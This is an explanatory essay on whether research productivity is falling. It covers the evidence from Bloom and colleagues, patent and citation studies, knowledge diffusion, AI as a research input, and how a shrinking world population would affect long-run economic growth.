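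They are right about the inconsistency, but percentages are the sensible choice for chips. A thousand extra transistors would have transformed a chip in 1971, when chips had a few thousand, but nobody would notice them on a modern chip with billions. For most of the crops, the choice hardly affects the direction of the result. If yields rise by the same amount each year while research effort grows, each researcher adds less, whether we count in bushels or percentages. Bloom and colleagues themselves wrote that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" That question is narrower than the one in the actual title, but it is the one that matters for forecasts of economic growth.

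The second objection is that no case study can show whether ideas in general are getting harder to find. Somebody who had studied vacuum tubes would have found diminishing returns and missed the transistor. Nicholas Bloom has likewise said in an interview that single fields obviously slow down and that the question is whether enough new ones replace them. The case studies are still useful evidence against the theory that research productivity is constant within each product, which they were meant to test. Finding out whether new fields make up for old ones requires economy-wide data.

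Those data rest on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. TFP does include much besides technology. But if research productivity had stayed constant, the 23-fold rise in research effort would have raised technology's growth rate 23-fold. If technology grew by even 1% a year in the 1930s, it would have grown by 23% a year in the 2000s, and no plausible measurement error is large enough to account for that gap.

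Smaller errors could still change β a lot. Dividing effort growth of 4.3% by TFP growth of 1.5% gives a β of 2.9. If technology had really grown by 2.5% a year all along, β would be only 1.7. The evidence that research productivity has fallen is therefore much stronger than the evidence that β is 3.1.

The blog Nintil raises another possibility, that some companies got worse at research. If only Intel's spending is counted, research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 347. Most of that drop reflects Intel's growth from a firm with 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 into a giant. The main estimate instead uses about forty firms.

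The possibility that firms now do a different kind of research is harder to dismiss. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be spending more to defend their market position. Such spending would raise measured research effort without adding much to technology, even if useful ideas were as easy to find as ever. EIG, an American research group, reports on a study by Fort and co-authors which found that firms get no fewer ideas per research dollar than before, though that result depends on how well patents measure ideas.

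### Does growth add or multiply?

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. According to NYU Stern, his business school, he used British data from 1600 to 1914 and American data from 1890 onwards. On this view, the growth rate should fall even if the economy is as inventive as ever, because a constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

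Philippon finds that the size of the yearly gain rose in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. Over a long period, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks much like accelerating growth. His model predicts that growth rates will eventually approach zero, but only if the yearly gain does not rise again.

Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over short periods. Starting from 100, adding 1.5 units a year gives 130 after twenty years, while growing by 1.5% a year gives 135. After a century the figures are 250 and 443. The results of statistical tests on a few decades of data can therefore depend on how the economist models yearly deviations from the trend. A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, a forum thread, reports a critique which found that this modelling choice explains most of linear growth's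 advantage in recent data, and that exponential growth fits the longer record better.

In a later paper, *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence for additive growth in the United States, even when they start their statistical analysis from the assumption that it is unlikely. They also find that professional forecasts and TFP in other countries fit an additive pattern rather than an exponential one. This makes additive growth a serious candidate for describing the recent past, though it doesn't settle the dispute about earlier centuries.

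Even if growth were additive, researchers would be less productive than before. If technology gained the same number of units each year while research effort rose 23-fold, each researcher now adds about one twenty-third as many units. In the ideas production function, this implies a β of nearly 4, because a β of 1 produces a straight line only when research effort is constant. Philippon's evidence therefore weakens the claim that invention as a whole has slowed, but it supports the finding that each step takes more research.

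### Whether the average researcher has changed

Some of the decline in research productivity may come from less able researchers rather than from ideas getting harder to find. If the most able people become researchers first, each expansion of research brings in less able people. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, as researchers' share of the workforce tripled.

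Nobody can observe research ability directly, so they inferred it from earnings. They used a national survey of college graduates to compare people who left research with people who stayed. Those who left had been earning less, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. They then used changes in the spread of earnings to extend the estimate back to 1960. Most of the fall in ability came from the expansion of college education, which brought less able students into the pool of possible researchers.

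Researchers' average ability should stop falling once research stops taking a larger share of the workforce, but a high β would keep making research harder for as long as technology advances. Economists who attribute the whole decline in research productivity to β will therefore predict too little long-run growth. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating the two effects makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which adds half a percentage point a year in Jones's 1995 model.

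The correction to β is probably smaller than that. A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, and subtracting this from the 4.3% yearly growth in effort lowers β from 3.1 to about 2.2. Even this correction may be too large, because dividing research spending by wages is already meant to adjust for differences in ability. However, Bloom and colleagues admit that college graduates as a group may have become less talented, in which case the average graduate's pay is a poor measure to divide by.

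The estimate also depends on pay reflecting research ability, which is doubtful for scientists whose discoveries mostly benefit other people. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, so a halving of ability would still leave a fourfold fall unexplained.

### Why harder ideas do not imply stagnation

A positive β only means that growth depends on what happens to research effort, which has so far kept rising.

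Suppose that research effort stops growing altogether. With λ equal to 1 and an initial growth rate g, the growth rate after t years is

g / (1 + β × g × t)

If technology is growing by 2% a year and β is 3.1, the growth rate drops to 1% after about 16 years and to 0.5% after about 50. The rate never reaches zero, and after 50 years technology is almost 60% more advanced than at the start. With the β for chips, growth would take 250 years to fall from 2% to 1%.

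In Romer's version, a subsidy that permanently doubles the number of researchers doubles the growth rate for ever. With a positive β, the same subsidy speeds up growth only temporarily. Growth gradually returns to its old rate, but technology stays ahead of where it would have been. With a β of 3.1, it stays about 25% ahead, which is a large benefit.

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of rising education, better allocation of workers and a growing share of people in research around the world. None of these can keep improving for ever. The share of people in research, for example, cannot exceed 100%. If all three levelled off and research effort grew only as fast as the population, at say 1% a year, technology would grow 0.3% a year with a β of 3.1, or about 0.5% with a β of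 2.2. A shrinking population would lower that growth further.

Jones also sees ways for research effort to keep growing. China and India have many talented people who never had the chance to do research, and barriers have kept many women from becoming inventors. Removing these obstacles could raise research effort for decades, though not indefinitely. In the longer term, he thinks AI could assist researchers or even replace them, in which case effort could grow without a growing population.

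## Whether patents and scientific papers show innovation declining

Bloom and colleagues inferred research productivity from economic growth, so they could not tell whether researchers were making fewer inventions or companies were making less use of them. In a hypothetical example from an article in the online magazine Asterisk, plant breeders keep developing better seeds, but farmers keep sowing the old ones because they haven't heard of the new ones or think them too risky. Crop yields stagnate, and the breeders wrongly appear to have run out of ideas.

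Written as a product of two ratios, the problem looks like this:

growth / research effort = (inventions / research effort) × (growth / inventions)

Bloom and colleagues found a steep fall in the left side. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* points out that many combinations of causes could explain such a fall equally well. Telling them apart requires counting inventions, which economists have mostly done using patents.

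### Why patents per researcher once fell

The number of patents granted in the United States peaked around 1970 and fell for most of the decade, just as productivity growth slowed. Griliches (1989), in *Patents*, called this decline a "bureaucratic mirage" and traced it to the Patent Office. Applications had hardly declined, but the Office had fewer resources to examine them, and in 1979 it lacked the money to print patents it had already approved.

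The longer patent record was harder to dismiss. Americans filed around 64,000 applications a year between 1955 and 1986, with little trend, even though industry's research spending grew about 8% a year from 1953 to 1968. Kortum (1997) reported in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that American research employment grew sixfold over four decades while patenting stayed roughly constant. Patents per researcher therefore fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

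Kortum explained this with a model in which researchers draw possible production techniques at random and patent only those better than all earlier ones. After 9 draws, the next has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far, and after 99 draws, the chance is 1 in 100. So once researchers have made ten times as many draws, they need ten times as many new ones to get the same number of patents. If research employment grows by a steady percentage, the extra draws offset the worsening odds, and the number of patents per year stays constant.

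Griliches drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990), he attributed the fall in patents per research dollar to a change in what a patent meant. His earlier paper lists possible reasons. Courts became more hostile to corporate patents in the late 1930s, and some industries came to rely on secrecy or on being first to market. Rising wages also made applications more expensive to prepare, so companies probably stopped patenting minor inventions. He ruled out a shift of research towards industries that patent little, because it accounted for only about 3% of the fall.

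Kortum's model fits the figures, but it treats every patent as a record-breaking invention, which is the assumption Griliches doubted. Later evidence supports his caution. *Beyond Patents*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a surge in patenting since the mid-1980s without any lasting rise in productivity growth. If flat patent counts in the 1960s showed that ideas were running out, this surge should show that they had become plentiful again, which the productivity figures don't suggest.

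### Forty-five years of patents by American firms

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied inventions and growth in the same firms. They matched patents to confidential Census Bureau records of almost all private American employers from 1977 to 2021. They measured research effort with official surveys of R&D spending. Because the surveys cover few firms, they also used the payroll of laboratories, of professional and management offices, and of whole companies.

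Among the surveyed firms, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their 1977–1981 level by 2012–2016. This figure uses spending adjusted for consumer prices, whereas Bloom and colleagues divided spending by graduates' pay. Since pay for skilled work has generally risen faster than prices, Bloom's method would probably have made the increase larger, so this choice can't explain why the two studies' results differ.

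The choice of firms matters more. Among companies listed on the stock market, patents per research dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. Bloom and colleagues drew their firm-level evidence from listed companies, whose share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share fell further, from 78% in the late 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. Studies limited to listed companies or manufacturers therefore missed a growing part of American invention.

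Fort and colleagues also estimated the percentage change in a firm's patents that goes with a 1% change in its research spending, known as an elasticity. The table shows this alongside their estimates for the growth of sales per worker, their measure of labour productivity.

| Five years from | Elasticity of patents to R&D | Growth in sales per worker for each point of patent growth | Growth not explained by patents, size or age, relative to 1977 |
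|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 0.27 | 0.12 | – |
| 1982 | 0.30 | 0.47 | +0.21 |
| 1987 | 0.33 | 0.29 | +0.42 |
| 1992 | 0.35 | 0.23 | +0.20 |
| 1997 | 0.39 | 0.44 | +0.09 |
| 2002 | 0.43 | 0.35 | +0.20 |
| 2007 | 0.46 | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| 2012 | 0.51 | 0.37 | +0.10 |

Doing 10% more research was associated with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.9% more by the end, or slightly less using the elasticity of 0.48 from the paper's main text. The paper compares each firm with itself over time, so the increase doesn't simply reflect a difference between inventive firms and others.

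A higher elasticity means that patents respond more strongly to research, but a given budget may not yield more patents, because the general level of patenting can fall at the same time. Fort and colleagues estimated that level separately and found a significant, sustained decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis. But both declines appeared in simple patent counts, one relative to R&D spending and the other relative to total payroll. The results therefore suggest that patents did not become much harder to obtain, but they are weaker evidence that patents became easier to obtain.

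Even if patents per researcher have really increased, research productivity in Bloom's sense could still have fallen. Suppose a team starts with a stock of 100 ideas and adds 2 a year, which is 2% growth. Later the stock is 200 and a team of the same size adds 3 a year. The team finds 50% more ideas, but the stock now grows by only 1.5%. In the ideas production function, with λ equal to 1, this implies a β of about 0.4. With a β of 3, the later team would add only half an idea a year. If patents are a fair count of ideas, the evidence from Fort and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a β that high, but it is consistent with a small one.

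### Whether a firm's patents still raise its productivity

Fort and colleagues studied how inventions become growth by comparing firms' patent growth with their growth in sales per worker over five-year periods, controlling for firm size and age. In 1977–1982, an extra 10 percentage points of patent growth was associated with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker. In 2012–2017, it was associated with an extra 3.7 points. They say the relationship has tended to strengthen, but most of the increase depends on the low figure for the first period. Since 1982 the estimates have moved up and down without a clear trend, so the phrase "fairly steady" in their abstract is more accurate.

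Productivity growth not explained by patents, size or age peaked in 1987–1992, then fell close to its starting level. Part of the peak is an artefact of the Census Bureau adding finance, insurance and property to its sales data in 1992.

Fort and colleagues also broke down the total sales growth of patenting firms, this time including firms that opened or closed. Growth in patents predicted 19 of the 70 points of sales growth over the forty years to 2017, or 27%, and between 1 and 4 points in every five-year period. Growth in employment predicted another 26 points. Everything else added 18 points over the fifteen years covering 1982–1987 and 1992–2002, but only 4 points over the fifteen years from 2002 to 2017. Invention within firms seems to have kept contributing to sales growth while something else weakened.

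The unexplained part could still involve ideas. In Romer's theory, an invention matters so much because other firms can use it too. The analysis links each firm's growth only to its own patents, so if firms began learning less from one another, the loss would appear in the unexplained part. A firm's patents may also help it take customers from a rival, which raises its own sales without adding as much to the economy. The relationship also doesn't prove that patents cause growth, since a thriving company may both patent more and sell more.

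*Beyond Patents* cites a figure from Anne Marie Knott of Washington University that corporate revenue per research dollar fell by 65% in thirty years. This seems to show a much larger problem, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of patents with later growth. Revenue per research dollar falls whenever companies spend a larger share of their revenue on research, even if each invention is worth as much as before.

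### Whether a patent is still the same amount of invention

If companies now patent smaller advances, patents per research dollar can rise without any increase in invention. To account for this, Fort and colleagues counted the citations each patent received within five years. They excluded citations from the same company's patents, because companies sometimes surround a product with many related patents to keep competitors away. Citations per research dollar rose until the last decade of the data and then levelled off.

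Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, which they defined as the top 5% of patents since 1836 by a score from *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021) by Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy. The score divides the similarity of a patent's wording to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones. A patent with a similarity of 0.1 to earlier patents and 0.3 to later ones scores 3, because it used unfamiliar language that others then adopted. A patent with a similarity of 0.3 to both scores 1. According to Asterisk, the high scorers include the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food.

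Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply during the computer and internet boom, then fell sharply, but ended above their 1977 level. This suggests that new fields produce bursts of invention that later fade, so the trend depends heavily on which years we compare.

Aakash Kalyani's *The Creativity Decline* measures originality differently and reaches a more pessimistic result. Kalyani calculated the share of two-word technical phrases in each patent that had not appeared in any earlier patent, and found that this share had dropped dramatically. Only patents with many new phrases were associated with significant gains in a firm's productivity and stock market value. Kalyani also found that inventors tend to file their most original patents early in their careers and more derivative ones later, so a shortage of new inventors could reduce originality even if the supply of possible ideas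 had not changed.

The two text-based results are compatible. The average patent can become less original while the number of outstanding patents does not fall, because companies file many more minor ones. New phrases are also an imperfect sign of new ideas, since an inventor can combine familiar components in a valuable way or give an old component a new name.

Fort and colleagues give another reason to think patents are still meaningful. If most patents had become trivial, the relationship between patents and growth should have weakened, and it didn't. This is reasonable, though a growing firm might file more patents even if they were trivial. The argument also leaves out inventions that firms keep secret, which Fort and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

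### Disruptive papers and the missing references

The best-known evidence of declining originality comes from citations. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) analysed about 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which measures whether later work that cites a paper also cites the paper's predecessors.

Suppose a new paper cites three older ones. Over the next five years, ten papers cite the new paper, the older ones or both. Six cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its predecessors, and two cite only the predecessors. The index is

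(6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score suggests that the new paper has displaced earlier work. If two papers had cited only the new one and six had cited it along with its predecessors, the score would be −0.4, suggesting that the new paper built on earlier work without replacing it.

Park and colleagues found that the average score of papers fell by 92% to 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. In the social sciences, it fell from 0.52 to 0.04. Patents' average score fell by 79% to 92% from 1980 to 2010. An earlier study by Funk and Owen-Smith, listed in the literature inventory of *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), also found a decline across 2.9 million American patents from 1977 to 2005.

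The most serious objection concerns papers whose references are missing from the database. If the three references in the example were missing, all eight papers that cite the new one would appear to cite none of its predecessors, and its score would rise from 0.4 to 1. Holst and colleagues showed in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that such papers were more common in the early years, and attributed the reported decline to their falling share. Most of these papers did contain references in their original documents. A plotting error left their scores of 1 out of the published charts, although Park and colleagues had included them in the averages.

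Park and colleagues had checked their result against networks in which they shuffled the citations at random. But the shuffling kept each paper's number of references, so papers with no references still scored 1. Holst and colleagues found that the decline also appeared in the shuffled networks.

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) describe a related problem with patent data in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*. The data left out citations to patents from before 1976, so a patent from 1980 seemed to have few predecessors, while one from 2010 had nearly all of its predecessors in the data. They calculated that this explained 88% of the decline in patents' measured disruptiveness, and found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980.

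In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the database used by Holst's group had almost three times as many entries without references as their own. After excluding those entries from the critics' database, they still found a statistically significant decline, which they considered large enough to matter. Their reply makes it likely that some decline is real, but with millions of papers, even a small decline can be statistically significant, and the original figures of 90% or more are no longer reliable estimates of its size.

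The timing of the decline also matches economic growth poorly. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the preprint of the original study, shows that the average score of papers fell by about 0.15 between 1945 and the mid-1950s. A substantial part of the decline therefore came before or during the fastest productivity growth of the post-war era, so the index isn't a reliable indicator of how much science contributes to growth.

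Park and colleagues also found that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed nearly constant. If that is right, researchers still produce about as much highly disruptive work as before, but it takes many more of them to do so. This is more consistent with the finding that research productivity has fallen than with the claim that innovation has stopped.

### How inventions could come to matter less

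If firms are still inventing but growth is weaker, inventions may be spreading more slowly. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), Akcigit and Ates modelled industries in which a leading firm competes with a follower that sometimes catches up. When catching up becomes less likely, the gap between the two firms widens. The leader can then charge higher prices, the follower has less reason to invest, and starting a company becomes less attractive.

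American data show several of these changes. In figures compiled by Fort and colleagues, the share of firms that were no more than five years old fell from 44% in the 1980s to 33% in the 2010s, and their share of jobs fell from 16% to 11%. Firms with at least 10,000 workers increased their share of jobs from about 24% to 28%. Akcigit and Ates compared slower catch-up with changes in corporate taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm as explanations for the decline in dynamism. Asterisk reports that slower catch-up accounted for almost all of the decline.

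Akcigit and Ates interpret this as slower diffusion of knowledge. The Asterisk article is rightly more cautious, because Akcigit and Ates's model includes only the chance that a follower catches up with the leader, and many things could reduce that chance. Patents may prevent followers from copying a leader's technology, or followers may understand it but lack the customers or money to use it. Jerry Coughter, writing for SSTI, an American organisation that promotes regional innovation, adds shortages of skilled technicians and suppliers.

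A firm's market share affects how much of the economy benefits from its good ideas. If two firms have equal numbers of workers, and one produces 100 units per worker while the other produces 60, the average is 80. If the better firm expands until it employs three quarters of the workers, the average rises to 90 without any new invention. Asterisk cites a study by Decker and colleagues that found productivity within American firms kept growing at its earlier rate, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

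Some evidence also suggests that the market rewards inventions less than it used to. According to Asterisk, Fort and colleagues found in the 2025 version of their study that the average patent's value had fallen, as measured by the rise in a company's share price when it receives a patent. The fall could equally mean that good inventions earn less or that patents have become less important.

Weaker diffusion explains the years after 2004 better than the slowdown of the 1970s. The share of young firms was already falling during the productivity revival of 1995–2004, so a decline in start-ups doesn't by itself prevent fast growth. Caballero and Jaffe, in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* (1993), used patent citations to study an earlier period and found that knowledge took only one to two years on average to spread between inventors. They also found that old ideas had become less useful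 for producing new ones over the twentieth century, which supports the view that research got harder. But citations show only what inventors know, and ordinary companies may take much longer to adopt a technology.

### What would happen if AI supplied many more ideas

If growth is slow because each new idea takes more research, AI that does research addresses the problem directly. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* accepts that more and better researchers would be the right remedy in that case, but argues that the study by Fort and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation for slow growth. Goldschlag, who co-wrote the study, works for the group. With a high β, growth would speed up as AI researchers were added, but their number or ability would have to keep rising to sustain it.

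If the weakness lies in how ideas spread, AI could produce a boom in inventions with a much smaller effect on growth. Tripling the number of useful ideas would not increase their total use if each reached only a third as many firms. In estimates by Fort and colleagues, growth in patents predicted about 2 percentage points of patenting firms' sales growth over 2012–2017, or 0.4 points a year. If AI doubled the growth of every firm's patents and the relationship held, these firms' sales would grow roughly 0.4 points a year faster. A much larger gain would have to come from firms using others' inventions or from inventions that patents don't capture.

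AI might also change how fast ideas spread. A small manufacturer could use it to understand and install technology that previously required specialists, which would help lagging firms catch up. But if the best systems depend on data or computing power that only large companies have, the gap between them and the leaders would widen. Productivity growth among firms that don't invent anything would be a good indicator of which is happening, because it should rise in the first case and stay weak in the second.

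Patent counts would become less informative in either case. AI can make applications cheaper to write, so companies may seek patents on advances they would once have left unpatented. Grants might not rise with applications, since Griliches found that they depended mainly on the number of examiners. A large increase in AI-assisted inventions could leave the number of patents granted almost unchanged until the Patent Office expanded or automated its work.

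## What a shrinking population does to growth

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people go into research. In the long run it can grow only as fast as the world's population, which the United Nations expects to start falling this century.

### The long-run growth rate

In the ideas production function, growth is steady when S^λ × A^(−β) stays constant. If research effort S grows by n a year and technology A by g, that product grows by λn − βg. When g is above λn/β, the product shrinks and growth slows down. When g is below λn/β, growth speeds up. As long as n is positive, growth settles at

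g = λn / β

If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the estimate for the American economy, then technology grows by about 0.3% a year when research effort grows by 1% a year.

If research effort stays constant, growth slows but never stops. Technology that starts out growing by 1% a year doubles after about 240 years, then takes another 2,100 years to double again.

If effort shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling. A research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year will only ever do as much work as today's workforce would do in 100 years, however long it carries on. With η for the yearly rate of decline, and A₀ and g₀ for today's technology and its growth rate, the ceiling is

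A₀ × (1 + βg₀ / (λη))^(1/β)

The table starts technology at 100, growing by 1% a year, and again sets λ to 1 and β to 3.1.

| Yearly change in research effort | Growth rate after 50 years | Level after 50 years | Level after 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4.3% (US average since the 1930s) | 1.3% | 183 | 361 | Grows 1.4% a year |
| +1% | 0.5% | 143 | 181 | Grows 0.3% a year |
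| 0% | 0.4% | 135 | 158 | Growth rate fades to zero, no ceiling |
| −0.5% | 0.3% | 132 | 149 | Ceiling of 189 |
| −1% | 0.3% | 129 | 142 | Ceiling of 158 |

After fifty years, technology is only about 10% more advanced if research effort grows by 1% a year than if it shrinks by 1% a year. Slowing the growth of effort from 4.3% to 1% reduces technological progress far more. For the next few decades, the end of rapid growth in research therefore matters more than whether the population rises or falls. Population decline still greatly affects total output. If the population also falls by 1% a year and income per person follows technology, the economy in the last row shrinks by about a fifth over fifty years, even though income per person rises by 29%.

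These figures are for the world, or at least for all the countries that produce new ideas. Jones warns against applying the formula to a single country, since Japan and Kenya both use ideas from other countries. Slow growth in a country with a shrinking population is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

### Why past growth was faster

American GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year, several times the rate the formula gives for population growth alone. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) traces growth in output per hour between 1950 and 2007 to its sources. Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* gives a rougher estimate of the sources of growth in GDP per person since the 1950s.

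| Source of growth | Fernald and Jones, points a year | Jones, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| More education and skill | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | – | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent | – | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| More people | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In both versions, about four fifths or more of the growth came from changes that can't continue forever. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in school and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later cohorts have spent little longer. The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62%, mainly because women took jobs. Talent was better used because discrimination against women and Black Americans weakened, which let more people do the work they were best at. Jones treats the estimate of this gain as uncertain, and cites other research suggesting that the allocation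 of resources within manufacturing got worse.

The division between the last two sources is less solid than it looks in the table. Jones assumed that λ/β is one third and that the labour force grew by 1% a year, so he attributed 0.3 percentage points to population growth and the rest of the growth in ideas to the rising share of researchers. Fernald and Jones got a ratio of 0.38 by dividing growth in ideas of 1.6% a year by growth in researchers of 4.2%. Both calculations assume semi-endogenous growth theory, so they can't be evidence for it. The limits on schooling and on the share of people in work don't depend on the theory, however.

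If all the one-off sources ran out, growth in living standards would fall from 2% a year to about 0.3%. Fernald and Jones say they don't know when this would happen. One source, growth in the number of researchers, already seems to be weakening. According to Jones's survey, American research employment grew by 3.4% a year in 1981–2003 but by 2.1% in 2003–2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth in research employment fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but Jones doubts that all Chinese research should count, because some of it reproduces what other countries already know.

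### How soon the population may fall

A population eventually shrinks if women have too few children to replace their own generation. The replacement level is about 2.1 children per woman in countries where few people die young, and slightly higher for the world as a whole.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.23 births per woman in 2026. Its main projection has the population peaking at 10.29 billion in 2084 and falling to 10.18 billion by 2100. The UN was due to publish a new edition in July 2026, according to energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026). That month, Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) still gave 10.3 billion as the UN's projected peak.

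In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the UN has missed recent falls in births in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they put world fertility at no more than 2.19 children per woman, just under the 2.20 they estimate is needed to keep the population stable in the long run. They concede that the gap is within measurement error. If present trends continue, they expect the world's population to keep growing until about 2056, because the large generations already born will go on having children, and to peak at around 9 billion.

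The UN's past revisions support the lower figure. It cut its projection of the 2100 population from 11.21 billion in its 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in its 2024 edition. Wood Mackenzie notes that China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. Low fertility has also spread well beyond rich countries. Qazinform lists 2025 rates of 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico.

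None of these projections has the world population falling by 1% a year this century. In the UN's main projection, it falls by less than 0.1% a year between 2084 and 2100. In the UN's low-fertility scenario, it falls from 8.95 billion in 2053 to 7.0 billion in 2100, or about 0.5% a year. The lower rows of the earlier table therefore describe the next century better than this one, unless research stays concentrated in the countries whose populations shrink first.

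### An empty planet or an expanding cosmos

Most growth models assume that population is constant or rising. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asked what happens if it keeps falling. In the outcome he calls the Empty Planet, living standards approach a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero. If ideas get harder to find, population falls by 1% a year and technology initially grows by 1%, incomes end up 60–90% above today's. Even in Romer's version, where ideas don't get harder to find, incomes stop at 2.7 times today's level. When ideas do get harder to find, Jones estimates that it takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the ceiling. Those figures correspond to a population decline of 0.5% a year, and at 1% his formula gives roughly 50 to 75 years.

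The alternative is the Expanding Cosmos, in which population and living standards both grow without end. In the simplest version of the model, fertility alone determines which outcome occurs. A family may see little difference between having slightly more and slightly fewer than two children, but over centuries that difference separates endless growth from a population that shrinks toward zero.

Jones then lets people in his model choose how many children to have. Parents care about their descendants but ignore the ideas their children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own family line. In his main example, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year if nobody intervenes. On the best path, the population grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%.

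A government could move the economy onto that path by subsidising children, but only if it acts in time. As the population falls, the stock of knowledge becomes so large relative to the number of people that one more person's ideas add almost nothing to it. In Jones's example, once technology growth drops below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy ends in the Empty Planet. By his equations, an economy whose technology now grows by 1% a year would take about 240 years to slow to that rate, so the better outcome would still be possible after a few decades' delay.

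The Expanding Cosmos is the less believable of the two. To reach it in Jones's example, people would spend 46% of their time having and raising children, compared with one eighth if nobody intervenes. Population growth of 1.16% a year would also multiply the population about 100,000-fold in a thousand years, and the model includes no limits on land or resources. The Empty Planet requires only that fertility stay below replacement and that the supply of ideas depend on people.

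A shrinking population gains from having more machines per person only if it shrinks faster than the machines wear out, and Jones compares a population decline of perhaps 1% a year with wear of 3–5%. Better education doesn't solve the problem either, because a generation with sixteen years of schooling is more capable than one with none, but no more capable than the previous generation with sixteen years. Living standards would fall, rather than level off, if societies gradually lost knowledge, as Tasmania's small population did over thousands of years.

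Jones stresses that none of this is a forecast. He names several developments that could prevent this outcome, including medical advances that cut death rates enough for the population to grow despite low fertility, and AI that does research.

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, make a broader case against depopulation in *After the Spike* (2025). They argue that a shrinking population will not automatically stabilize at a comfortable size. If fertility stays below replacement, each generation is smaller than the last, whether the population is 8 billion or 80 million. Like Jones, they value other people as a source of ideas. They add that a large population makes it worthwhile to produce things with high fixed costs. If a treatment for a rare disease costs $1 billion to develop, 10 million patients can cover that at $100 each, but 1 million would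 have to pay $1,000 each.

The argument about fixed costs would hold even if ideas weren't getting harder to find. It also means a shrinking market could discourage research before a shortage of talented people did. But the incentive to do research also depends on how much each customer can pay, so if customers get richer, total spending could keep rising for some time after the population peaks.

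### What could postpone the slowdown

Even a shrinking world has plenty of people who could become researchers. Jones points out that fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research. The United States, Western Europe and Japan have about a seventh of the world's population, so he finds it easy to imagine the number of researchers growing threefold or sevenfold as other countries develop. If λ/β is one third, that would eventually raise incomes by 44% or 91%. If half the effect arrives within a century, annual growth would be 0.2–0.4 percentage points higher over that period.

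A tripling would let research effort keep growing at 4.3% a year for about 26 years, and a sevenfold increase for about 45. Fernald and Jones also expect China, India and other emerging economies to keep the number of researchers worldwide growing rapidly for at least several decades. China produced almost no PhDs in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it was producing 25% more than the United States. But China's contribution may fade sooner than India's because its population is already falling (by 3.4 million in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie).

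Women are another large source of unused talent. They made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. That looks like an upper limit, because if as many women as men became inventors, the number of inventors would rise by about three quarters. Under the growth formula, that would add slightly less than 0.2 points a year. Children from poor neighbourhoods also rarely become inventors, even when they do well at school, partly because few of them grow up around inventors.

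Together, the estimates for new research countries and for women add up to 0.5–0.7 percentage points a year for a century. The true total is probably lower, because both estimates could count the same people, such as women in India who never had the chance to do research. Even the full amount would replace only about half of the 1.3 points that TFP growth contributed in Jones's accounting, so growth would slow, but living standards would still rise this century.

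Longer careers would help less. If researchers worked for 45 years instead of 40, there would eventually be about 12% more of them at any time. This could offset a decline of 0.5% a year for roughly 24 years, and would raise the level of technology by about 4% in the long run. Repeating the gain would require extending careers again.

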